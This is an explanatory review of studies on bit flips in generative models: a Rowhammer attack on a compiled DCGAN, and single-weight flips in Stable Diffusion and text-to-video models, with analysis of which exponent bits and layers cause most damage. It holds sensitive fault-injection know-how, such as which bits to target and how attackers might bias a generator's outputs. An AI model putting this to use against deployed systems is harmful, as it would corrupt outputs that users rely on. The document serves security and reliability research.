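The label test alone would allow a rough comparison with classifiers, because a classifier that guesses among ten categories gets about 90% of its answers wrong, which is close to the 85% of changed labels required of the generator. But Chen and colleagues give only the combined count, so readers can't tell how many of the 16,634 bits passed the label test.

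### Three kinds of damage

The paper shows sample pictures from the undamaged generator and from three damaged versions, each with a different bit flipped. All four generators started from the same random numbers, so the differences between their pictures come from the flips.

In the first damaged version, 1s and 9s replace the varied digits. The 9s come in two styles, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the flip altered what the generator had learned about digits rather than just duplicating an image.

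The two styles rule out the simplest explanation, that the program was copying one picture of a 9 over and over, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the claim. The flip left every weight intact, so everything the generator had learned was still stored, and reloading the program would bring back the full range of digits. The damaged code may have discarded most of the variation in the random numbers, so that the later layers could only turn what remained into a handful of shapes. Two of those shapes could look like 9s even if the flip affected nothing specific to that digit.

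In the second version, the picture quality drops but the digits remain readable. In the third, both the quality and the digits are lost.

The first kind of damage is the most worrying for users. Someone who sees one clean 9 has no reason to suspect a fault, and would notice the problem only after seeing many pictures. It is still easy to spot here because the generator draws only ten digits and takes no prompt. The third kind would be obvious from a single picture.

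The paper doesn't report how common each outcome was. The collapse to two digits might have been the outcome for thousands of the 16,634 bits or for only a few.

### How a broken instruction could change the digits

Chen and colleagues examined 60 harmful flips by hand in LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, but they didn't trace what went wrong inside the generator. In their table, 56 of the 60 cases fall into four groups. The numbers in one row add up to 26, although its stated total is 30. The last column below is an inference from how a GAN works.

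| What the flip broke in LeNet | Cases | Possible effect in a digit generator |
|---|---|---|
| a condition, so the program skipped a calculation | 22 | the same few pictures again and again |
| the address for reading inputs or writing results | 18 | missing or misplaced parts, or fewer kinds of picture |
| the alignment of numbers in memory | 14 | extreme values that overwhelm the picture |
| the alignment of the instructions themselves | 2 | undefined values and a ruined picture |

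*BITSHIELD* gives an example in which a bit flip makes a function return too early, skipping some of a layer's calculations. The memory reserved for the layer's output may then still contain only zeros, so later layers receive the same input for every photograph and the classifier always gives the same answer. This fits the paper's survey of 13 classifiers, in which an average of 80.53% of the harmful code bits pushed most predictions to a single label when flipped.

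If the same thing happened in a generator, every list of random numbers would produce the same picture. The damaged DCGAN still drew two digits and two styles of 9, so the random numbers must still have affected the output, which fits a partial failure better.

One of the LeNet cases shows how that could happen. A compiled program often splits the work of a layer among several threads, which run at the same time and write their results to different parts of memory. In this case, the flip broke the calculation of where each thread should write, so they all wrote to the same place.

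Suppose this happened in an early layer of the generator, where four threads each compute 250 of the layer's 1,000 output numbers. After the flip, all four threads write to the same 250 places and overwrite one another. The other 750 places keep whatever was there before, perhaps zeros. The next layer then receives at most a quarter of the information it was trained to use, and many different lists of random numbers give it nearly the same input. The weights of the later layers determine which shapes come out, and in this generator those might be 1s and 9s.

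The same failure in a late layer would probably have a milder effect. The earlier layers have already set the digit's overall shape, so losing part of the output might leave gaps or misplaced strokes in a digit that people can still read, which would match the second outcome. In the compiled classifiers, the harmful bits were spread fairly evenly throughout the code, so early and late layers were both exposed.

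Misaligned numbers could explain the third outcome. LeNet stores each number in four bytes. One flip shifted where the program wrote its results by two bytes, so when the program read them back, it combined half of one number with half of the next. This can produce huge values, and Chen and colleagues give 100 million as an example. Such values spread from layer to layer and dominate the final result. A DCGAN normally ends with a function that maps every value into a fixed range, so huge numbers would come out as solid black or white instead of the strokes of a digit.

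Chen and colleagues believe the LeNet findings apply to other programs from the same compilers. That is plausible because a GAN's layers also compile into loops, conditions and memory addresses. To confirm the explanation for the generator, someone would have to look up which instructions were changed by the three flips shown in the paper's sample pictures.

### The physical test covered only classifiers

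Chen and colleagues also used Rowhammer to carry out their attack on a real machine with an ordinary Intel processor and a standard memory module. They attacked nine compiled programs five times each. A single flip was enough in 32 of the 45 attacks (71.1%), and 43 succeeded within three flips. No program crashed. Accuracy, which had ranged from 78.5% to 99.1%, fell to about 10%.

The paper describes the attack as successful on "all studied victim executables", but its results table lists only nine of the 16, all of them classifiers. The DCGAN image generator is one of the seven missing, so the evidence that the attack works on it comes entirely from simulation.

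There is no obvious reason the physical attack would fail on the generator. Rowhammer can flip only some memory cells, about one bit in 124,000 in the region the researchers scanned, so an attacker benefits from having many harmful bits to choose from. The DCGAN had more harmful bits than several of the classifiers that the attack broke, though its looser test may inflate the count. But an attacker who knew only the model's structure would also need the bits that are harmful in a stand-in GAN to be harmful in the real one, and the paper doesn't test this.

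An attacker who wanted a particular bias would face a harder problem. Chen and colleagues searched for bits that changed the pictures drastically, whatever the change was, and the collapse to 1s and 9s was one result. They don't show that an attacker could choose the digits, for example by finding a flip that produces only 4s.

For classifiers, they did count how many bits, when flipped, locked the model's answer onto each category, and the counts were very uneven. In a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing, 8,543 bits did this for trousers and none did for T-shirts. They concede that this may not count as a targeted attack in the usual sense, because the attacker can't be sure of the result.

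The problem is worse when the attacker doesn't know the victim's weights. The digits a generator can still produce after a code flip probably depend on its weights, so a flip that leaves only 1s and 9s in the stand-in might leave 3s and 8s in the victim, or nothing readable. An attacker who had the real weights could try all the vulnerable bits and pick an effect, but the main advantage of attacking the code is not needing the weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could force a generator of chest X-rays to produce only benign images, and so bias a model trained on them. They didn't test an X-ray generator, and their one experiment on a generator doesn't show that an attacker could choose such an outcome in advance.

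## What does Stable Diffusion draw when one weight is corrupted?

Flipping one bit in one of Stable Diffusion's weights usually makes no noticeable difference to the picture. But if the flip hits the weight's highest exponent bit, the picture can turn into fine noise, blurred strips of colour or large coloured blocks, depending on where the weight is in the network. Gao and colleagues presented these results at a nanotechnology conference in 2024. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was released in 2022 and is now old. Theirs still appears to be the only study that flips bits in single weights of a text-to-image generator and describes the resulting pictures.

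### Inside the denoiser

The denoiser of Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a U-Net with four down blocks, a middle block and four up blocks. The down blocks shrink the latent from 96 by 96 positions to 48, then 24, then 12 on each side. The middle block works on the smallest grid, and the up blocks enlarge the latent again. In the finished 768 by 768 pixel picture, one position covers a square 8 pixels wide at the first level, 16 at the second, 32 at the third and 64 at the deepest.

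Shrinking the latent discards detail, so the shortcuts pass each down block's results directly to the up block at the same level, which combines them with the coarser version from the level below.

The first three levels and the middle block contain transformers, while the deepest down and up blocks have none. Each transformer has three parts:

- **Self-attention** lets every position in the image draw on other positions, so that one headlight of a car can match the other.
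- **Cross-attention** lets every position draw on the words of the prompt.
- **The feed-forward network** processes each position separately.

Both kinds of attention use the same formula:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The queries come from the image. The keys and values also come from the image in self-attention, but from the encoded prompt in cross-attention. The softmax turns the match between a query and each key into shares that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

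The network computes the values by multiplying its input by a weight matrix, W_v. Suppose a flip raises one weight in W_v by Δ. That weight multiplies one particular input number x_k in each row k of the input, so the attention output at image position p changes by:

Δ × Σ_k a_pk x_k

Here a_pk is the share of attention from position p to row k. The rows are image positions in self-attention and the 77 rows of the encoded prompt in cross-attention. The flip can disturb every position in the image, but by different amounts, because these shares vary between positions. For a weight of 0.05 in float16, Δ is about 3,277.

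### How the experiment worked

In each trial, Gao and colleagues chose a random weight from one matrix, flipped its highest exponent bit and generated a picture for each of five prompts. They ran 50 trials per matrix and averaged the 250 CLIP scores. Every picture started from the same noise, so any difference from the undamaged model's picture came from the flip.

The prompts were the first five captions in a large dataset of web images and text. They describe a spiral notebook with beach umbrellas on it, a blue BMW M2, a Christian audiobook, an angle grinder and an Xbox controller. This is a small sample, and the captions are more like shop listings than the prompts people usually write.

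The tests covered the value matrices of both kinds of attention and the two matrices of the feed-forward network. The three down blocks have two transformers each, so they alone accounted for 24 matrices and 6,000 pictures.

The researchers left out the matrices for queries and keys. In an earlier study of BERT, a language model, they had found that flips in those matrices didn't affect how well the model sorted sentences by emotion. They also left out the matrix that processes the attention output, because in BERT it behaved much like W_v.

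The model size given in the paper casts doubt on the number format. The paper puts the parameters of Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 5.4 gigabytes in float16, with the U-Net accounting for more than two thirds. But *KDC-Diff* (2025) lists 865.9 million weights for this U-Net, which would take up only 1.7 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The 5.4 gigabytes looks like the size of the model in 32-bit format, where the same flip would enlarge a weight far more.

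The figure of 5.4 gigabytes is probably a minor error, because the second-highest exponent bit was 1 in only about two thirds of the weights. In the 32-bit format, it would be 1 in practically every weight.

### How far the scores fell

With no weights corrupted, the five pictures had an average CLIP score of 30.22. Flips in the value matrices of the down blocks lowered the average by about 5 to 13 points, and flips in the same blocks' feed-forward networks lowered it by about 9 to 12.

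For self-attention and the feed-forward networks, the damage varied little between down blocks, though it was slightly less in the third. Cross-attention flips did clearly less harm than self-attention flips in the first two down blocks, but their damage grew with depth. The up blocks showed the same pattern with less damage.

Flips in the middle block had little effect. The average score was 29.57 for flips in self-attention, 28.81 in cross-attention, and 30.05 and 30.08 in the two feed-forward matrices. The paper describes the pictures as almost the same as the undamaged ones.

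A fall of 13 points takes the average down to about 17, but it is hard to say how bad that is because the paper doesn't give a score for a picture of pure static. It also gives only averages for each matrix. An average fall of 5 points could mean that every picture got somewhat worse, or that a third of the flips lowered the score by 15 points each and the rest did nothing. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether a fault would be noticed.

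### What the pictures looked like

The paper shows damaged pictures for the BMW prompt only. These are the authors' descriptions for flips in the down blocks:

| Block | Self-attention | Cross-attention | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | tiny noisy pixels everywhere | complete car, background details gone | coloured car structure, corrupted by noise |
| second | blurry strips of colour | a colour block for the car, strips for the background | blurry coloured brushstrokes |
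| third | large blocks of colour | small colour blocks for car and background | large colour blocks only |

The CLIP score indicates little about the kind of damage. In the self-attention column, the three blocks had similar scores, yet one produced fine noise and another produced large patches of colour.

Flips in the up blocks caused the same types of damage but left more of the picture recognisable. For instance, the outline of the car was still visible after self-attention flips in the first and second up blocks.

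The picture from the first block's cross-attention is the most interesting because a user might accept it. Someone who asked for a BMW and got a complete car with little in the background would have no reason to suspect a hardware fault. Anyone who got one of the other eight pictures in the table would probably try again.

The error formula suggests how a flip could spare the car. In cross-attention, the size of the error at each position depends on which words that position attends to. If the positions showing the car attend to different words from those showing the background, a flip could damage the background much more than the car. This is a guess, and the paper's only explanation for the surviving car is the general one about resolution.

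The link between a flip's location and the type of damage rests on few published examples. The paper shows nine of the 6,000 pictures from the down blocks, all of the same car. The authors say that flips in a block's two transformers gave similar pictures, as did flips in the two feed-forward matrices, so they evidently looked at more pictures than they printed. But they don't say how they chose the examples, or how much the results of the 50 flips in one matrix differed from each other.

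### Do the explanations hold up?

Gao and colleagues' most convincing explanation is that the type of damage depends on the resolution of each block. An error on a 24-by-24 grid can't contain details finer than the grid, so when the up blocks enlarge it, each wrong value spreads over a square of the picture about 32 pixels wide. At the first level, an error can vary every 8 pixels, which looks more like noise.

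The up blocks help test whether the type of damage depends on resolution or on how early the error occurs. The latent passes through the high-resolution blocks first on the way down and last on the way up, so if timing determined the type of damage, the pattern should reverse in the up blocks. The same pattern appeared on both sides, as the resolution explanation predicts.

Shortcuts may add to the noise. According to *FreeU* (2023), a study of how the parts of a diffusion U-Net contribute to its pictures, the shortcuts mainly carry high-frequency information (fine detail). An error in the first down block can therefore reach the last up block without passing through the coarser grids.

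One part of the paper's explanation is doubtful, though. According to the paper, a flip in a shallow block corrupts all the positions of the smaller latent, while a flip in a deeper block corrupts only some of them. But a transformer applies the same weights at every position, whatever the size of the grid, so a flip at either depth can corrupt every position. The size of the squares is enough to explain the pattern.

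#### Why self-attention flips do more harm

The paper's explanation for why flips in self-attention and cross-attention have different effects doesn't fit the model's design. According to the paper, a flip in the cross-attention value matrix corrupts only the values there, while a flip in self-attention goes on to corrupt the keys and values of cross-attention. But those keys and values come from the prompt, which self-attention doesn't change. The error would instead reach the queries and change which words each position attends to.

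Even with that correction, the explanation fits the scores poorly. It predicts that self-attention flips should do more harm at every level, but the gap was clear only at the first two levels, in both the down and up blocks. In the middle block, cross-attention flips did slightly more harm, lowering the score by 1.4 points against 0.65 for self-attention. That difference is small and could be chance, since these averages come without a measure of spread. The results for the feed-forward network are also hard to explain. It comes after cross-attention in each transformer, so its errors reach cross-attention only in later transformers, but flips there lowered the score about as much as flips in self-attention.

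#### Why the up blocks suffer less

When a flip is in an up block, the down blocks still work properly, and the paper argues that their intact results, arriving through the shortcuts, dilute the error. When the flip is in a down block, the shortcuts carry the error too.

This is plausible for the first denoising step. After that, however, the latent contains the error, so the down blocks receive damaged input at the next step and the shortcuts carry the damage too. Wen and colleagues criticize the study more generally for overlooking what happens between steps.

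Shortcuts could still help in later steps. Wen and colleagues found that after a one-off error, the remaining steps tend to bring the image back towards what it would have been, so intact down blocks may partly repair a damaged latent. But a corrupted weight in an up block would keep adding damage, including in the last step, after which no denoising remains to correct it.

A simpler possible explanation is that an error in an up block passes through fewer layers before the end of the step, so it has less opportunity to grow. Researchers could separate the two explanations by corrupting a down block while feeding the up blocks shortcut data from an intact copy of the network. If the shortcuts are responsible, the picture should improve a lot. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

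#### Why the middle block hardly matters

Other research supports the result for the middle block. *BK-SDM* (2023), a paper on making Stable Diffusion smaller, removed the whole middle stage from version 1.4 without retraining the rest. This deleted 97 million weights, or 11.3% of the U-Net, but raised the FID only from 13.05 to 15.60. For many prompts, the loss of quality wasn't noticeable. *NanoSD* (2026) cites three other compression projects that found that the middle block and the deepest down and up blocks contribute little.

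Corrupting a block is different from deleting it, however. A deleted block adds nothing to the picture, while a weight of 3,277 can send large wrong numbers to the up blocks. The network's ability to work without the middle block therefore doesn't explain why it can also work when that block's output is badly wrong. Later layers rescale their inputs, which may limit the damage, but Gao and colleagues didn't investigate this.

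### Fifteen of the sixteen bits hardly mattered

All these results are for the highest exponent bit. Each of the other bits was also flipped, 50 times per position, to justify that choice, and only the highest exponent bit caused an obvious fall in the CLIP score.

A random flip hits that bit about 6% of the time. If flipping any of the other fifteen bits does nothing, the average fall from a random flip in the value matrices of the down blocks would be about 0.3 to 0.8 points, compared with 5 to 13 when that bit flips. Few pictures would show a fall close to that average, since about 94% of flips would have no visible effect and the remaining 6% would cause most of the harm.

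The check covered only one value matrix, in the self-attention of the first down block, and only the BMW prompt. It also relied on the CLIP score, which could easily miss a flip that changed the car's wheels or the street in the background. The result is still believable because it fits float16 arithmetic and the authors' findings on BERT.

A later study shows that this finding applies to a single corrupted weight but not to many errors at once. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026), Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues at the chip maker AMD tested 16 models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to find out which bits a chip can safely leave unprotected. They mostly flipped bits in intermediate results, and often flipped the same bit in every number of a table.

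Even under that much stress, the lowest six bits of a float16 number were safe to flip in both versions of Stable Diffusion, but flipping the bits just above them degraded the pictures. Mubarik and colleagues flipped one bit position in 1% of the numbers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared the pictures with the originals using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that gives identical pictures a score of 1. Flipping the seventh-lowest bit gave a score of 0.950, the eighth 0.873 and the ninth 0.568. All three are fraction bits, and flipping fraction bits in one weight had almost no effect in Gao and colleagues' tests.

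The same study provides some evidence that location matters in a U-Net. Mubarik and colleagues added a little random noise to one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a time and compared the resulting pixels with the original picture's. The typical pixel error was nearly twice as large for the most sensitive layer as for the least sensitive one. They don't say which layers these were, so the result can't confirm the ranking of down, up and middle blocks. That ranking also may not apply to newer generators with transformer denoisers, which have no down or up blocks. In one such video model, Coalson and colleagues found nearly the same damage wherever the flip was.

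### Parts of the model that nobody has corrupted

Gao and colleagues didn't test the U-Net's convolutional layers, the text encoder or the image decoder. Mubarik and colleagues' tests on image generators don't make up for this, because they mainly covered attention and feed-forward layers inside the denoiser.

The text encoder would be particularly useful to test because it runs before denoising begins. A flip there would leave the denoiser intact but give it a wrong description, so the denoiser might produce a clean picture of something the user didn't ask for. The image decoder runs after the content of the picture is largely settled, so a flip there seems more likely to damage colours and textures than to swap one object for another. Both predictions are based on the order in which the parts run, and no experiment supports them.

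Another important omission is the query and key matrices of cross-attention. The authors skipped them because of a sentence-sorting test on BERT, which has self-attention but no cross-attention. In an image generator, the match between queries and keys determines which words influence which parts of the picture. An enormous weight in the key matrix could give one word nearly all the attention, perhaps at the expense of the word for the background or for an object's colour. Mubarik and colleagues flipped bits in the products of queries and keys, and flips in the exponent ruined the pictures. But they flipped the same bit throughout the table of products, so their result doesn't show what one corrupted weight would do.

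The experiment also couldn't have detected social bias, because none of its five prompts asks for a picture of a person and it didn't count features such as gender or skin colour. Testing for bias would take many pictures of people for each bit flip, each generated from different starting noise.

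## How often does a random fault change what an image or video shows?

A random fault in one of a video generator's weights visibly changed 28% of the videos that Coalson and colleagues inspected, and a random fault in one intermediate result changed 7%. These are rates per fault, because every video came from a model they had deliberately damaged. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for still images. Wen and colleagues measured how image generators respond to arithmetic errors, but their results differ from the video study's on when and where a fault does the most harm.

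### One fault per video

Coalson and colleagues tested the text-to-video models OpenSora, CogVideoX-2B and Latte. Each has a transformer denoiser with one to two billion weights. The researchers generated two-second videos from 550 prompts, 50 from each of 11 categories such as colour and human action.

To simulate a memory fault, the researchers flipped two of the 16 bits in a random denoiser weight, generated one video and then restored the weight. They flipped two bits because the error-correcting memory in modern GPUs repairs single flips but not double ones. To simulate a computational fault, they flipped one bit in one number that a layer produced, at one randomly chosen denoising step. A single flip was realistic here because the hardware doesn't correct such errors.

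They repeated this 100 times for every combination of prompt, model and fault type, with a new random fault each time. That makes 55,000 videos for each pair of model and fault type, or 330,000 in total.

The scores come from the benchmark in *VBench* (2023), which rates videos on 16 measures. The Quality Score is a weighted average of the seven that cover how good a video looks regardless of the prompt. The Semantic Score comes from the other nine, which cover how well the video fits the prompt. The Total Score combines the two, giving quality four times the weight.

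### Small falls in the scores

The Total Score fell by 0.3% to 3.7%, depending on the model and the type of fault. The Quality Score fell by 0.2% to 2.5% and the Semantic Score by 1.1% to 8.8%. The margins of error were at most 0.23 points, so the larger falls are certainly real, but a fall of 0.3% is hard to distinguish from no change.

Memory faults lowered the scores 2.4 to 8.6 times as much as computational faults did. Coalson and colleagues think this is mainly because a corrupted weight stays corrupted at every denoising step. But each memory fault also flipped two bits instead of one, which doubles the chance of hitting the most harmful bit. If the damage is proportional to that chance, the extra flip accounts for a factor of 2, leaving a factor of 1.2 to 4.3 for persistence and other causes.

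The researchers also conclude from the larger fall in the Semantic Score that flips are more likely to alter what a video shows than how well it is rendered. The scores are weak evidence for this because a video of pure static contains none of the objects in the prompt and fails the semantic measures completely, so a small share of ruined videos can lower the average. The measures for object class, multiple objects and human action fell most, by 14.2% to 23.7%. One would expect this if some videos showed nothing recognisable, even if every clean video had the right content.

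### What the videos looked like

Looking at the videos gives better evidence. Coalson and colleagues picked 50 damaged videos at random for each combination of model and fault type and sorted all 300 by hand.

| Result | Memory fault (150 videos) | Computational fault (150 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| minor change or none that anyone would notice | 72% | 93% |
| at least one substantial difference | 17% | 2% |
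| severe distortion | 11% | 5% |

Two examples come from OpenSora, which was given a prompt about a dilapidated phone booth on a sidewalk. After one memory fault, the video had an extra tree and different paving, but it still showed a phone booth on a sidewalk. After another fault, every frame was random static.

With only 150 videos per fault type, the true rates could plausibly be from about 21% to 36% for memory faults and from about 4% to 12% for computational faults. Sorting the videos also meant judging what counts as substantial, and the paper doesn't report how many people did this or whether they knew which type of fault each video had. Still, the gap between the two fault types is too large to be chance.

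The 17% in the middle row matters most to users, who will notice static but probably not an unexpected tree.

### Why the averages hide this

Suppose that out of 100 videos, 11 turn to static and lose half their score, while 17 gain a tree or a new background and keep the same score. The average score falls by 5.5%, which looks like a slight decline across all the videos, even though 28 have visibly changed and 72 are fine.

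It is realistic to assume that a new tree doesn't lower the score, because VBench doesn't compare the damaged video with the one that the intact model would have made. If the damaged video is attractive and fits the prompt, it scores well.

Some of the measures don't react much even to obvious damage. *WorldJen* (2026), a paper on a rival benchmark, reports that VBench's measures of subject consistency, background consistency and smooth motion are all close to their maximum for modern generators, at about 0.97 to 0.99. A black screen would presumably also score well on them, because nothing in it changes from one frame to the next. In the fault experiment, the subject and background measures moved by between −0.3% and +1.4%. One of the semantic measures rose by 11.2%, although random damage is unlikely to have made the videos better.

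*DisCa* (2026), a paper on speeding up video generation, has an example of the same problem without any hardware faults. One accelerated version of the generator HunyuanVideo produced malformed or collapsed objects for prompts as simple as "A bottle.", yet its Quality Score was 81.8%, slightly higher than the original's 81.5%. Its Semantic Score was 66.6%, down from 73.5%, but the Total Score fell by only 1.4% because the Semantic Score makes up a fifth of it.

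Language models have a similar problem. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found that the models seemed to withstand random flips when judged by overall accuracy, but inspecting their answers showed that the quality of the text had dropped significantly.

### One bit causes most of the fall

How much a fault lowers the scores depends mostly on whether it flips bit 14, the highest exponent bit of a bfloat16 weight. The bits are numbered from 0, the lowest fraction bit, to 15, the sign. Coalson and colleagues grouped their memory faults by the higher of the two bits each fault flipped. In Latte, faults in the bit 14 group lowered the 16 measures by 46.3% on average, while faults in every other group lowered them by at most 3.4%.

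A little arithmetic shows how much of the overall fall this explains. If the two flipped positions are always different, there are 120 possible pairs. Bit 14 is the higher one in 14 of them, so its contribution to the average fall is:

14/120 × 46.3% ≈ 5.4%

Latte's scores fell by an average of about 6.3% across all memory faults, based on the figures for attention layers (6.3%) and feed-forward layers (6.4%). Bit 14 therefore accounted for roughly 85% of the fall. This average is larger than any fall in the Total Score because it weights all 16 measures equally, and nine of them are semantic.

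The researchers counted the pair made up of bit 14 and the sign bit under bit 15, in a group of 15 pairs. If this pair does as much harm as those in the bit-14 group, it alone would give the bit-15 group an average fall of 46.3% ÷ 15, or about 3.1%. Bit 14 may therefore also account for most of the highest figure outside its own group, 3.4%.

The other two models showed broadly the same pattern. In OpenSora, the measures rose by up to 3.9% after flips in other positions. The researchers attribute this rise mainly to that model's noisier results.

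Flips in the other 15 bits can also visibly change a video. In the hand-sorted sample, 28% of the videos changed visibly, but only 12.5% of memory faults flip bit 14 (15 of the 120 pairs, counting the pair with the sign bit). Even if every flip of bit 14 caused a visible change, more than half of the visible changes must have come from faults that did not flip it.

Faults that include bit 14 may have mostly produced static, while the other faults produced the extra trees. The share of severely distorted videos, 11%, is close to the 12.5% of faults that include bit 14, but the paper doesn't break the sample down by bit, so this is a guess. If it is right, the faults that are hardest for a user to notice are also the ones that VBench doesn't detect. It would also cast more doubt on Gao and colleagues' finding, based on the CLIP score, that 15 of the 16 bits hardly mattered in Stable Diffusion.

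### bfloat16, float16 and float32

Coalson and colleagues compared number formats for only one model, CogVideoX. After memory faults, its Total Score fell by 3.1% in bfloat16, 1.8% in float32 and 1.2% in float16.

They explain that bfloat16 uses half of its bits for the exponent and covers the same wide range as float32, so a random flip is more likely to cause a large error. The results fit this explanation well: two random flips hit the highest exponent bit 12.5% of the time in a 16-bit format and 6.25% of the time in a 32-bit one, and the fall in float32 was a little over half of the fall in bfloat16. In float16 the chance is also 12.5%, but the flip multiplies a small weight by 65,536 instead of 2¹²⁸, which evidently does less damage.

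Mubarik and colleagues reached a similar ranking by counting how many of the lowest bits a chip can leave unprotected. Across their 16 models, the safe number was 4 of 16 bits in bfloat16, 6 of 16 in float16 and 15 of 32 in float32. They also found that when two or three neighbouring bits flip together, the highest one determines the damage, which supports grouping such faults by their highest flipped bit.

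However, float32 isn't necessarily safer in practice. The comparison gives every model exactly one fault, but the same weights take up twice as much memory in float32 as in either 16-bit format. If faults are equally likely in every bit of memory, a float32 model gets twice as many on average, and its expected fall becomes 3.6%, slightly more than for bfloat16. Float16 still has a smaller expected fall than either.

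### Errors in the arithmetic of image generators

Wen and colleagues studied only computational errors and assumed the stored weights were intact. They report detailed results for two generators with transformer denoisers: DiT-XL, which generates images of ImageNet categories, and PixArt-alpha, which takes written prompts.

Both generators used 8-bit integers for their weights and inputs. When a layer multiplies these and adds up the products, the hardware stores the sum as a 32-bit integer because it needs more room. The researchers flipped random bits in these sums, then used LPIPS to compare each picture with the one the undamaged generator made from the same starting noise.

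As in the video study, flips in low bits hardly mattered and flips in high bits did most of the damage. But the effect also depended strongly on where and when the errors occurred:

- Errors in early denoising steps changed the picture much more than errors in late ones.
- The first transformer block was markedly more sensitive than the middle and later blocks.
- The embedding layers, which prepare information such as the step number for the rest of the network, were about as sensitive as the blocks or more so, even though they have far fewer weights.

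A diffusion model settles the layout and main objects early, so an early error can change what the picture shows. It spends the remaining steps on texture and detail, so a late error tends to leave a patch of noise. Wen and colleagues can offer only hypotheses about why the blocks differ. They suggest that the first block works on raw, unstable input, while later blocks make fairly small changes to a signal that mostly passes straight through. The embedding layers are probably sensitive because every block uses their output at every step.

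The same researchers found that diffusion models partly correct errors as they generate an image. They disturbed the calculation at an intermediate step and tracked the value of one pixel through the remaining steps. The value jumped away from its normal course, then drifted back. Small errors had often disappeared by the last step, but large ones could leave visible marks in the finished picture.

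This seems to conflict with the result for early steps. If later steps repair errors, the earliest errors should do the least harm, because the most steps remain to repair them. A possible explanation is that the denoiser can remove only what doesn't belong in a plausible picture. It may smooth away a stray bright pixel, but if an early error has moved the goldfish to the left, the picture is still plausible, so the later steps wouldn't move it back.

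### Do the step and the block matter?

Coalson and colleagues expected early faults to do more harm, for much the same reason, but found that the denoising step had no clear effect in any of their three models. The block where the fault occurred also made little difference. In Latte, the average fall ranged from 4.8% to 7.3% across the transformer blocks. Only OpenSora showed some difference between layer types, with an average fall of 2.7% for feed-forward layers and 0.7% for attention layers.

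| | Coalson and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output | two-second videos | still images |
| Amount of damage | one fault per video | random flips at a chosen rate |
| Numbers hit | bfloat16 | 32-bit integers |
| Measure | VBench | LPIPS |
| Effect of the step | none clear | early steps most sensitive |
| Effect of the block | small | first block most sensitive |

The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement. If an early fault leads to a different but equally good composition, LPIPS rises because the picture has changed, but the VBench score stays the same because it reflects only the video's quality and how well it fits the prompt.

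There is some direct evidence that pictures can differ from the originals without scoring worse on quality measures. When Wen and colleagues tested their repair method on PixArt-alpha under heavy errors, the pictures had an average LPIPS distance of 0.226 from the originals. Yet the CLIP score didn't change, and a score that predicts which pictures people prefer rose from 0.768 to 0.777. Mubarik and colleagues also compared pictures with the undamaged originals, and they too found large differences within a model. When they added noise to one layer at a time, the typical pixel error was nearly five times as large for the most sensitive layer of DiT-XL as for the least sensitive, and four times as large in PixArt-alpha.

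The measure can't be the whole explanation, though. In *ASSERT*, Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied chips that store weights as analog quantities and multiply inside the memory, which is efficient but makes every weight slightly wrong. They switched these errors on for only part of a 100-step run and measured the results with FID, which doesn't compare a picture with its own undamaged version. Errors during the first 20 or so steps still did by far the most harm, and the same errors during the last 20 did little. So when the damage is heavy enough, early errors make the pictures worse as well as different.

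The amount of damage seems to matter. Coalson and colleagues flipped one bit at one step, whereas Wen and colleagues set an error rate, and even a low rate means many flips. Without protection, DiT-XL kept its normal quality up to about one wrong bit in 100 million. A rough count from the model's dimensions gives about 300 million intermediate numbers per step, or nearly 10 billion bits, so even that rate would cause around 100 flips at every step.

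The number format also matters. A flip in a 32-bit integer changes it by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to about two billion, so errors come in every size, including medium ones whose effect could well depend on the step. In bfloat16, there are almost no medium-sized errors. A number smaller than 2 stays smaller than 2 unless bit 14 flips, in which case it can become extremely large or undefined. Such a value can ruin the video at any step, and later denoising cannot repair a latent full of undefined values. If most of the faults in the average either ruin the video or cause changes that VBench doesn't detect, regardless of the step, the average will show no effect of timing.

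Bit 14 caused most of the fall in Latte, so the similar results across blocks mainly show that an enormous weight is about equally destructive in any block. They are weak evidence about the effects of smaller errors. The block results also come from memory faults, whereas Wen and colleagues studied computational faults.

Finally, the video study may have been too noisy to detect whether the step at which a fault occurs matters. The average change for individual steps ranged from −3.6% to +2.6%. A random flip is very unlikely to improve a video by 2.6%, so variation of that size must be largely chance, and it is about as large as the total effect of computational faults. If a model runs 50 steps, each step receives about 1,100 of the 55,000 faults, and only about 70 of those hit bit 14. The finding is therefore compatible with a real but modest effect of the step.

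Tests on language models partly support the idea that early errors matter more. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that, on maths and programming problems, the model Phi recovered less often from faults in the first word fragments of an answer than from faults in later ones. The pattern was less regular in one maths problem examined more closely, where faults at two steps lowered accuracy by up to 10% and faults at most other steps were harmless.

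### Why a corrupted weight gets less repair

Self-repair works best on an error that happens once. Zhong, Yan and Zhang (2025), in *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models*, derive a formula that shows why. They were interested in the small errors that come from compressing a model, but the reasoning also covers bit flips as long as the errors are small. For a common sampling method with no added randomness, the error in the latent develops roughly like this:

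δ_{t−1} = (A_t + B_t J_t) δ_t + B_t e_t

The step number t counts down towards 0. δ_t is the error already in the latent, and e_t is the new error that the denoiser makes at this step. A_t and B_t are fixed numbers from the scheduler, and J_t describes how much the denoiser's estimate changes when the latent changes. The bracket determines whether an old error grows or shrinks, and the last term adds a new one.

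A computational fault makes e_t nonzero at only one step. If the bracketed term shrinks errors by 10% per step, an error of size 1 introduced halfway through a 50-step run shrinks to 0.9²⁵, or about 0.07, by the end.

A corrupted weight contributes a new error at every step. If each one has size 1 and pushes the latent in the same direction, they add up to:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 9.9

Old errors shrink as quickly as before, but new ones keep replacing them, and the final error is about 140 times as large. Real errors vary in size and direction from step to step, so the true ratio could be much smaller.

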